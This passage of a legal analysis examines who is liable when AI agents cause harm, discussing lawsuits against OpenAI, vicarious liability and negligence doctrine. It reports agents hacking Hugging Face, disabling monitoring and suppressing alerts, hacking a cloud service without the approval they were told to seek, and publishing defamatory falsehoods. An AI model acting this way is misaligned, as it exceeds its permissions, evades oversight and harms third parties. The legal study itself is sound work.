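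A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023), California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. But the court required that the practice threaten the organisation's existing mission, and it did not count work done for the lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work. If a judge agrees, the case could end before the court decides whether OpenAI can blame its agents.

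If the case survives, LASST still has to prove knowledge. It alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The agents' written reasoning supports the first allegation. One agent wrote that the plan was "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written this, a court could often treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. LASST would need a court to extend that rule to software, and section 1714.46 does not require courts to do so.

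The allegation about OpenAI's staff avoids that difficulty but needs more evidence. LASST points out that OpenAI resumed the tests in July even though agents had taken control of an internal software tool called Artifactory on 26 June. This is good evidence of carelessness, but wilful blindness normally means someone strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. The public timeline alone probably does not show that, though OpenAI's internal messages might.

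LASST wants an injunction and its legal fees, not damages. The proposed injunction would cover the AI agents OpenAI builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). However, one of the orders LASST requests would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. If the agents broke into another company without OpenAI's staff realising, OpenAI could say that it had not broken that order. LASST has also asked for a wider ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, which might avoid this problem.

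OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit", and the case is pending. Even if LASST wins everything it asked for, Hugging Face will receive no money.

### California v OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the same two OpenAI entities in the same court on 16 November, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. Unlike LASST, he does not have to show that he lost anything, because state law authorises him to bring these claims for the public.

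According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and remove the danger to the public. The state also wants OpenAI to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, return any money or property it improperly obtained, and give up profits from the violations.

California Attorney General Bonta rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to Xinhua, he says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators.

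Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September. Bonta alleges that the company replied mostly with public material and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

Boone reports that OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out, and said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. This case is pending too.

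### Why nuisance and unfair competition?

The state's claims avoid several of the problems LASST faces. Bonta can sue without owning a hacked computer or having Hugging Face join the suit. More importantly, he can concentrate on what people at OpenAI decided before the attack. They reduced the safeguards, resumed the tests and made promises about safety.

A public nuisance claim requires that someone substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares. An unfair competition claim based on misleading statements requires only that the statements were likely to deceive people. Neither requires proof that an agent, or anyone at OpenAI, intended to hack Hugging Face. Arguing that the AI acted on its own even helps the state, because OpenAI's decision to test its agents without adequate monitoring looks worse the less predictable it says they are.

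Bonta can also use later disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October admission that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. After that admission, OpenAI would find it hard to call another escape unforeseeable. Unfortunately, using disclosures this way also gives AI companies a reason to disclose less.

The weakness of the public nuisance claim is that it stretches a doctrine traditionally used for problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court allowed the state to use it against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing the danger. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a drug company's marketing of opioids and threw out a $465 million judgment. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by everyone.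 Bonta answers that anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer has to pay for protection against the next escape.

The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each misleading statement as a violation, the total could be much higher. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, counting the misleading communications individually. Either way, civil penalties would not compensate Hugging Face or its customers.

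Other plaintiffs are making similar use of the Unfair Competition Law. On 12 November, four non-profits, with Whitmer among their lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They too want an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) covers a wider set of incidents, including the false tip to Philadelphia's police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library.

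### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a more general answer to the problem of intent in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that if liability depends on intentions and AI has none, people could escape liability by using AI. They propose applying objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of what the actor actually intended, and holding responsible the people and companies that design and use the AI.

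A court could ascribe an intention to the AI, for example by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its actions. Or it could drop the question of intention and ask whether the people behind the AI took reasonable care. The law already does both with humans. A careless driver cannot escape liability by proving that he meant well. Ayres and Balkin add that a principal should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

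This means a court would not have to decide whether "this is arguably unauthorized" expressed real knowledge or was merely text that a model produced, a question about machine minds that judges are badly placed to settle. But the two methods have different consequences, as defamation and hacking show.

### The test of defamation

Ayres and Balkin would ask whether a company had designed its system with reasonable care to reduce the risk of defamatory output. This test could help Scott Shambaugh, the programmer the agent MJ Rathbun attacked online, because he would not need to show that anyone meant to lie about him. He could argue that a careful operator would read an agent's posts about named people before letting it publish them. He would still have to identify the operator. He could also sue only over false statements of fact, because American law gives broad protection to opinions, such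 as an accusation of prejudice.

A victim can still lose under an objective standard. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a journalist using ChatGPT received a false claim that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It found that the journalist had not believed the claim and that Walters had not proved negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them.

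The proposal works much better for private people like Ruth than for politicians and other public figures. Since *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), the US constitution has required public officials, and later other public figures, who sue for defamation to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. Legislatures and state courts cannot simply replace this with a test of reasonable care. A claimant could argue that AI companies know their models invent facts, but by that reasoning a company would be reckless about every sentence its model wrote, including the true ones.

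A German court took another approach in June 2026, when it held that the AI-written summaries in Google's search results are Google's own statements. On that view, Google cannot defend itself by saying that the AI chose the words. This makes good sense for a company that publishes AI output on its own page under its own name, but it is less clearly right for the developer of a model that someone else used to run MJ Rathbun.

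Even when the words are the company's own, the claimant may not get damages. German courts generally don't need proof of fault to order someone to stop repeating an unlawful statement, but they usually need proof of intent or negligence to award damages. Someone like Ruth could get the post taken down but might still have to prove carelessness to recover the value of her lost orders.

### The test of hacking

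Ascribing intent works well for the break-in at Hugging Face. If a person used stolen credentials, ran code on someone else's servers and copied private files, a court could easily infer that he meant to enter without permission. It could draw the same inference from what OpenAI's agents did. The inference would not hold for an agent that opened a stranger's invoices because it misread a page, since a person who did that by accident would also lack the intent.

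The court would still need a reason to hold OpenAI responsible for the ascribed intention. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their task, so there is a strong case for holding it responsible. The case is weaker against a customer who gave a harmless instruction to an agent she did not design.

Ascribing intent is much harder to justify in a criminal case, because it could make criminals of innocent customers, as the Ninth Circuit feared in the Amazon case. If Maria's agent broke into a competitor's database to compare prices, it would be unfair to convict her of a deliberate crime she neither planned nor knew about. Courts could avoid this by ascribing intent only in civil cases, but section 502 and the CFAA each use the same words for crimes and civil claims. A legislature would probably have to write a separate civil rule.

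Many victims would also benefit more from a test of reasonable care than from a finding of intent. Under California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured's "wilful act". If a court treated the agent's intention as Maria's own, her insurer could argue that it did not have to pay, and Ruth might win her case and collect nothing. If the court instead found that Maria had been careless, the insurance would still be available.

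## Is a principal liable for an AI agent as for an employee?

If Maria had sent a human assistant to buy her oak, and the assistant had posted the lie about beetles, Ruth might not have needed to prove anything about Maria's own conduct. An employer usually has to pay for the wrongs an employee commits at work, even if the employer took every care and knew nothing about them. This is vicarious liability, which American lawyers often call *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". To use it, Ruth would have to establish three things:

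1. The assistant committed a wrong against her.
2. Maria was the assistant's employer. American courts ask whether she controlled, or had the right to control, how the assistant did the work. English courts also accept relationships that closely resemble employment. A self-employed contractor who chooses his own methods normally falls outside the rule.
3. The assistant committed the wrong within the scope of the job.

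Most of the argument is usually about whether the act was within the scope of employment. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on how to tell AI agents apart for legal purposes, cites the test in the American Restatement of 1958. An act is outside the scope if it differs in kind from the authorised work, happens far outside the authorised time or place, or has too little to do with serving the employer. English courts ask how closely the wrong was connected with the tasks the employer had assigned.

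An employee can disobey orders and still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus, against his employer's written instructions. The employer had to pay because the driver was doing his job, though badly, and trying to win passengers for the company. This is a good comparison for Ruth, whom a rival's helper also harmed in the course of business.

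### When an employee goes on a frolic

An employer is not liable if the employee had stopped doing the employer's work altogether when the harm occurred. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge distinguished a driver who takes a detour while on his master's business from one who is "on a frolic of his own". *Frolic*, a legal encyclopedia entry by Lehman and Phelps, defines a frolic as something an employee does during working hours for personal purposes only.

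Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* gives an example of a close case. Someone hired to move furniture stops on the way to buy packing tape, which he needs for the job, and a lottery ticket, which he doesn't. During the stop he hits a parked car. Courts have heard many cases like this, and whether the one who hired him is liable depends on the details.

An employee's motive can also affect whether the employer is liable. An auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues online. Morrisons had given him the data as part of his job, but in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against it.

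### The case for treating software as an employee

Several scholars would apply these rules to AI. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could treat software as its operator's agent. Anat Lior made a similar argument about harm in 2020, modeled on *respondeat superior*. There are three good reasons for this approach: the principal chose to use the agent, profits from its work, and can limit what it does. A victim like Ruth had no say in whether or how the agent was used.

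In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes calling an algorithm "employed" if a corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The corporation would then be liable for the algorithm's wrongs as it is for those of its human employees. Like Gabriel Weil, Diamantis warns that companies can otherwise reduce their liability by automating jobs.

Diamantis's test works well for OpenAI, which built, ran and supervised the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It is harder to apply to Maria. She gets the oak, but other people designed the software, and she can only write its instructions, set its budget and switch it off. The software maker has more control but gets only a subscription fee.

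### The missing employee

The main legal obstacle is that vicarious liability requires two persons, and the current Restatement of Agency requires an agent to be a person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) concludes that an AI can be neither an employee nor an agent, so *respondeat superior* does not apply. It adds that an employer who uses an AI to screen job applicants may lack the control the doctrine requires, because the AI acts autonomously and sometimes unforeseeably.

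A court could get round that requirement by analogy, but it would still have to find a wrong, because vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong the employee committed. If software owes no duties, it cannot breach one, so the principal would not be vicariously liable.

One line of old cases makes this obstacle seem slightly smaller. In *Schubert v August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), a man injured his wife by driving carelessly while working. New York law did not let a wife sue her husband, but the state's highest court let her sue his employer. So an employer can be liable for a worker whom the victim cannot sue. But the husband was still a person who had driven carelessly, and the law only shielded him from his wife's claim. To extend this reasoning to software, a court would have to ask whether the software's act would have been a wrong if a human had done it. That is a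 sensible question, but asking it would change the doctrine.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms now gives English lawyers fairly clear guidance on this point. The taskforce, an initiative of the industry body LawTech UK, aims to clarify how English law applies to new technology. The Ministry of Justice supports it, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Two other judges are members. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

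The Taskforce set up a group to study AI in December 2024. Six barristers drafted the statement with advice from a wider group of experts. They consulted on a draft in January and February 2026, according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*. The final version came out on 7 July. It covers unintentional harm and excludes data protection, how AI forms contracts, public authorities' use of AI and the economic torts, such as deliberately inducing someone to break a contract. The statement is not law, but Mishcon de Reya expects courts to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

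The Taskforce takes the strict view that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does, because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable for the harm, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully, as for any other mistake at work.

This is probably a correct account of current English law, but it has an awkward result. Suppose Maria employed a buyer who carelessly let the agent post on the market without checking. Ruth could sue Maria for the buyer's carelessness. If Maria then dismissed the buyer and let the agent run by itself, she would have no employee to answer for, so Ruth would have to show that Maria herself had been careless.

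### Duties that cannot be delegated

The final statement adds a passage on non-delegable duties. A person who owes such a duty can hire someone else to do the work but remains responsible for it. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, though it can pay the patient and then claim a contribution from the developer.

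In the leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a schoolgirl suffered a serious brain injury during a swimming lesson run by contractors. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty it could not delegate. In such cases, the victim normally has to show that the contractor was careless. What a patient must show is less clear when an AI tool misreads a scan and its developer took reasonable care. Mishcon de Reya understands the Taskforce to mean that the trust would probably be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool's use. A court might reach that result by comparing the tool's reading with that of a competent radiologist.

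These duties are rare, however. They protect people who depend on an institution for their care, such as patients, pupils and prisoners, and Ruth doesn't depend on Maria.

### Can a principal supervise an AI agent?

Vicarious liability exists partly to encourage employers to prevent wrongs. They can hire carefully, supervise, offer bonuses for good work and dismiss people who cause trouble. Noam Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, he draws on the economic theory of principal-agent problems, which arise when people delegate work to someone who knows more than they do or wants something different. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective for agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

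He gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said whether the agent may mislead customers or pass work to other agents, or when it should ask for permission. Fear of losing a job or going to prison would keep a human trader within some of these limits without being told. An AI agent has neither fear, and the user would struggle to check thousands of transactions.

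*How to Count AIs* points out that making the principal pay does not deter harm she had no practical way to prevent. *AI Agents are not ready*, a 2026 paper on agency law, also argues that liability cannot deter the agents themselves.

This is a good objection to one reason for vicarious liability, but it doesn't defeat the rule. Maria may be unable to supervise each message, but she decides whether to use an agent and whether to let it post in public. If she had to pay for the harm, she would have a reason to withhold that permission. Employers also pay for accidents they could not have prevented, because they profit from the work and can insure against its risks. Those reasons apply whether or not threats can change how software behaves.

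### Agency law as a list of design requirements

Desai and Riedl would rely mainly on engineers, rather than judges, to achieve the aims of agency law. They treat that law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and then look for technical ways to meet it. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or an action from another. A human agent who exceeds his authority may face a lawsuit afterwards, but an API can block the request. The market's API could, for example, reject any order from Maria's agent above £2,000.

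They also find that current computer science leaves out loyalty, a duty that human agents owe their principals, and they want developers to train AI agents in it. They suggest that an agent explain its plan before acting, so that the user can correct it.

The proposal would probably prevent many mistakes, and preventing harm is better than suing over it, but somebody still has to pay for the mistakes that get through. It works best for actions that software can check against a rule, such as payments. The beetle message was ordinary text in a text field, and no API could have detected that it was false. An agent's loyalty wouldn't protect Ruth either, since a perfectly loyal agent might have served Maria well by driving customers away from a rival.

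### Developers as shadow principals

Maria is the obvious principal, but the software maker also instructs her agent. Christina Lee, a law professor at the University of San Diego, calls developers who design and market agents "shadow principals". Her forthcoming article, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these developers have a lasting but hidden influence over agents and fit no existing category of agency law. She argues that courts therefore have no clear basis for imposing duties on them to protect users and third parties. She proposes adapting existing duties, such as loyalty, to cover them.

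The Regulatory Review gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer secretly configures it to favour shops that share revenue with the developer. Suppose Maria's software maker had a similar deal with another sawmill and secretly instructed the agent to steer buyers there. If the agent then falsely claimed that Ruth's oak had beetles, it would be strange to treat Maria as the only person it was working for.

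English courts can already hold two employers liable for one worker. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's assistant crawled through ducting and broke a sprinkler, which flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held both his employer and the firm supervising him on site vicariously liable. If software counted as a worker, a court could use this reasoning to hold a developer liable as well as a user. Lee's point still matters because a developer's control is much harder to see than a foreman's. Ruth would need the hidden instructions to prove that control, and she has never dealt with the company that wrote them.

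### Mobley v Workday

A court can avoid the problem that software is not a legal person by treating the company behind the software as the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* illustrates this with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches novels to publishers. LitAI, which can owe duties and pay damages, would be the novelist's legal agent, and the software would only be LitAI's tool.

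*Mobley v Workday* is the main American case to use a similar idea. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and that every application failed. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not the prospective employer, so he argued that it had acted as the employers' agent.

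In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed that theory to proceed. Federal discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and other courts had held agents liable when employers delegated traditional hiring functions to them. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her observation that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

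To show what could go wrong without such a rule, Judge Lin imagined software that automatically rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, according to *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*. If the developer intended this and the employer didn't know, the employer would lack the intent needed for deliberate discrimination, and the developer would escape liability unless the law could treat it as the employer's agent.

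In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case conditionally certified the age claims as a collective action, which Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) says may include millions of applicants. On 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California's employment discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depended on its customers' liability. If Workday acted for employers in a way that the California law regulates, it is directly liable for its own conduct. She struck out one applicant's new race claim and a theory that Workday was itself liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

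Workday disputes the claims, and no court has decided whether its software discriminated. In July, Fellows (2026) described the case as "far from a final merits decision" in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*.

*Mobley* is of little help to Ruth because its theory depends on statutes that mention agents, and she has no such statute to rely on. She would still have to prove that Maria's software maker had wronged her.

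### How far did the agent depart from the plan?

Yao tries to preserve the rules for human workers by looking closely at what the agent did. Yao would have a court classify the harmful step by asking four questions about the agent's log:

1. Did a human give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
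4. Did the agent do something risky, such as an irreversible act or one affecting a third party, without asking for confirmation?

If the agent pursued the user's goal by means she had not authorised, as in the Davos case, Yao treats it like an independent contractor and the user is generally not liable. If the agent replaced her goal with another, it was on a "computational frolic", so the user's vicarious liability ends and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

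If the log shows that Maria's agent invented the beetles to push down the price of oak, the lie would be an unauthorised means to her goal. If nothing in the log connects the lie to buying oak, it would be a frolic. In either case, Maria would not normally pay as an employer would, though Yao would reduce her protection if she had knowingly given the agent broad powers. The main responsibility would go to the developer, or to a separate deployer that controlled the agent's permissions.

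Yao's questions are useful for finding out what happened, but the comparison with a contractor is doubtful. The law excuses people who hire contractors partly because a contractor runs his own business and can pay for his own mistakes, which an AI agent can't do. The American test is whether the employer has the right to control the work, even if the employer never uses it. Maria can interrupt her agent at any moment, change its instructions and tell it exactly which words to send, which is more control than most contractors would accept.

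### Testing the theory on MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh's case is a good test because the agent was doing a job much like a human programmer's. The claim would be defamation over the invented facts. Defamation normally requires at least negligence, and software cannot be negligent in the legal sense. A court willing to extend employer liability to AI agents would have to ask whether a careful person would have checked those facts before publishing them.

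The attack was arguably within the scope of the job. The operator had told the agent to submit code, blog about its work and "Don't stand down", and Shambaugh had just rejected some of that code. The operator can reply that a personal attack is a different kind of act from fixing bugs, and is more like the vendetta in the Morrisons case. But the Morrisons auditor wanted to hurt his employer, while MJ Rathbun's post defended the work the operator had assigned, so *Limpus* is the closer comparison.

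The operator is also the most plausible principal, since the operator set the agent's goals and kept it running. The companies that supplied the models influenced what the agent wrote but did not assign its task. Yao divides the episode into stages: the operator delegated a lawful task, the agent turned criticism into an attack, and the agent published the attack without human review. On that analysis, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs.

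If MJ Rathbun had been a human employee, Shambaugh would have had a strong claim against the operator, once he identified them. Under the Taskforce's view of English law, the same claim would fail at the start because there is no employee.

Shambaugh might do better in England by arguing that the operator published the post. The Taskforce suggests that a person is a publisher if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a person is more likely to count as a publisher if they reviewed the AI's output first or deployed the AI to publish to the public in the course of business. The operator told the agent to blog, but was apparently not running a business and denied reading the post. It would be unfortunate if that denial helped, because that would reward people for not checking what their agents write.

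### Should a departure from instructions excuse the principal?

The frolic rule excuses an employer when an employee causes harm while pursuing his own purposes. If a driver borrows the van to visit a friend, the trip is his own business, and he can be held liable for the harm he causes. When an AI agent does something wrong while running for a principal, the cause is how someone built it, the instructions and data it received, or chance. None of these is a private purpose, so the usual reason for excusing the employer is missing.

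A better test comes from an American case, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the dry dock that held it, which flooded the dock and made the ship slide off its supports. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because harm of this general kind was a characteristic risk of the Coast Guard's activities. By the same reasoning, Maria should not escape liability merely because she never asked for a lie, since language models are well known for inventing facts and she let one write to strangers.

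In California, section 1714.46, which bans the autonomy defence, might also stop a principal from arguing that the agent's conduct was a frolic. The principal could reply that the victim has to prove scope, just as with knowledge. But if courts extended vicarious liability to software and then let principals escape it this way, they would bring back much of the argument the legislature tried to remove.

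The strongest reason to keep some limit is fairness to ordinary users. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel should not have to pay if it hacks a bank, even though it was working for her at the time. The *Bushey* test can limit her liability, since hacking banks is not yet a characteristic risk of booking hotels. A company that runs agents trained to hack takes on a very different risk.

The limit should also protect a principal when a stranger takes over her agent, as the researchers did in *Agents of Chaos*. If a competitor of Ruth's had tricked Maria's agent into posting the lie, the agent would have been working for the competitor, and Ruth would have a human wrongdoer to sue if she could find him. She should be able to recover from Maria only if Maria had carelessly left the agent open to being taken over.

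## When is there a claim for carelessness or a defective product?

Victims who cannot sue as if the agent were an employee have two other main claims: that someone was careless with the agent, or that the software was a defective product. The two claims cover different losses, as a hypothetical accident shows.

A landlord uses an AI agent to run the hot water, alarms and shared file storage in a block of flats. The agent mistakes the live control system for an old one and resets it. The reset removes the limit on the water temperature, and the shower scalds Tom, who lives there with his sister, the tenant. The reset also erases a storage drive holding Tom's family photographs and sets off the fire alarm. The fire service closes the street, and Nadia's shop next door loses an afternoon's sales. The agent then emails the neighbours, falsely saying that bad wiring in Nadia's shop caused the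 trouble. Neither Tom nor Nadia has a contract with the landlord or with the firm that developed the agent.

### Who owes a duty to a stranger?

A negligence claim first requires a duty of care. The landlord clearly owes Tom one, because anyone who runs a building's hot water must take care not to scald the people who live there. Using AI doesn't change that. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, in its statement on AI harms, takes the same view of a radiologist, who owes the patient a duty of care with or without an AI tool.

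The developer's position is less certain. The Taskforce thinks the maker of a narrow application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, hard for users to spot and likely to cause harm. A firm that sells an agent for running buildings fits that description fairly well, but the company that trained the underlying general-purpose model probably doesn't. The Taskforce considers such a company unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, and people can put a general model to almost any use.

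The Taskforce says a developer that issues safety updates may be more likely to have taken on a duty. This seems to penalise responsible firms, but A&O Shearman expects the fear of being sued for *not* fixing a known fault to outweigh the disincentive to issue updates. The Taskforce also thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system, if it released a "source of danger" without suitable safeguards. It expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do much wider damage than misuse of a knife.

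American judges often ask at this first stage whether the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes large differences between states. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty question and leave it to the jury later. Most states keep it as part of the duty question, and most of those examine the particular injury or risk in detail. If a judge in one of those states decided that nobody could have foreseen an agent resetting the wrong controller, Tom would lose before a jury heard how the developer had tested the agent.

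*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out a harder case. IMDA put it to a working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta. In the case, Alice tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes the documents of other customers, some of whom become victims of identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before any high-impact step. Its written reasoning identifies the hack as high-impact, but the agent goes ahead without asking, on the grounds that she is asleep and the class might fill up.

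The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the firms could foreseeably harm the cloud company and its customers. It was less sure that the agent's maker was close enough to them to owe them a duty, because that would almost mean owing a duty to everyone. Tom is in a better position because he lives in the sort of building the product was sold to run, so its maker should have had people like him in mind.

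### What counts as careless?

In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for carelessness. A person is careless to leave out a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose making the agent ask before it resets any controller costs the landlord $100 a year in wasted time and prevents a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $300,000 injury. Leaving out the precaution is careless because it prevents an expected $300 of harm a year, which is more than it costs. English courts weigh much the same factors without using a formula.

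Nobody knows P for a new agent, but this is only a partial excuse because a firm can learn something about P by testing. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the Taskforce expects courts to look at how the defendant chose and tested the AI, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. But the Taskforce accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure genuinely difficult to predict.

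The Singapore group listed what each party in Alice's case could reasonably have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed any gaps it knew about. The assistant's maker could have tested for the same problems and given users a way to approve risky steps. The group proposed holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had already told the agent to ask first, and having to watch it constantly would be a heavy burden.

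The assistant's terms included a warning that it might take unexpected actions, and made users responsible for them. That warning to the landlord may help to show that the developer took care, but it doesn't take away the rights of Tom, who never saw it. Some of the group worried that if every firm in the chain wrote such terms, users would bear all the risk.

Tom's best argument is probably that nobody should have let the model reset a live controller without approval. An ordinary witness can give evidence about that, and Tom doesn't have to explain why the model confused two controllers.

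### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

Defendants will say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. The traditional reply comes from *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. He won because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

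IMDA uses the case to separate three things a defendant might foresee. A duty of care depends on foreseeing a risk of harm, and damages depend on foreseeing the type of harm, such as injury or financial loss. The defendant generally doesn't need to foresee how the harm happens. For example, a company whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that a trading agent could cause financial loss.

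The Taskforce similarly concludes that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. This test concerns the kind of act rather than the kind of harm, and the difference could decide a case. Financial loss is a foreseeable result of using Alice's assistant, but hacking a cloud company to book a class may not be a foreseeable kind of act, at least for her. Tom wins under either test, because scalding is the usual danger of hot water and the agent was there to change settings.

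Abungu offers a reason to resolve doubts in the victim's favour. He argues that developers' choices, such as putting performance ahead of a design that people can interpret, make AI systems opaque and unpredictable, so it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by pointing to that unpredictability. In states that consider foreseeability when deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care, he would have judges accept broad categories, so that physical injury from an agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse would always count as foreseeable. Juries would still consider the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the injury was too remote.

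This argument applies well to releasing agents but less well to designing them. Nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model whose decisions people can fully trace, so developers don't always choose opacity over an available alternative. But selling the agent anyway, and giving it control of a boiler, is a choice. Abungu also limits his proposal to personal injury, so it would not help Nadia, or Ruth, the sawmill owner.

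Some of the Singapore group went further and suggested that since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, everyone who uses one has foreseen that behaviour. If that were enough, any harm an agent did would count as foreseeable. The group noted that this problem would remain unless the type of harm was defined. It thought a court could call the hacking an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for a personal assistant. Even where harm is foreseeable, the victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that someone failed to take. The group accepted that the hack in Alice's case might have happened even though everyone took reasonable care, in which case negligence law leaves the loss with the victims.

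Most of the Singapore group nevertheless thought the common law could deal with many cases, though they expected victims to face serious trouble with proof and cost. The Taskforce also considers negligence flexible enough for AI. Burges Salmon, one of whose lawyers advised on the Taskforce's statement, summarises it as saying that careless users and makers of narrow applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. A&O Shearman adds, however, that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous agents without developing the law further.

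### Proving the cause

Tom must also show that the carelessness caused his burn. The usual test is whether he would have avoided the burn without the carelessness. If the landlord approved every request without reading it, an approval step would not have prevented the burn, so its absence did not cause it.

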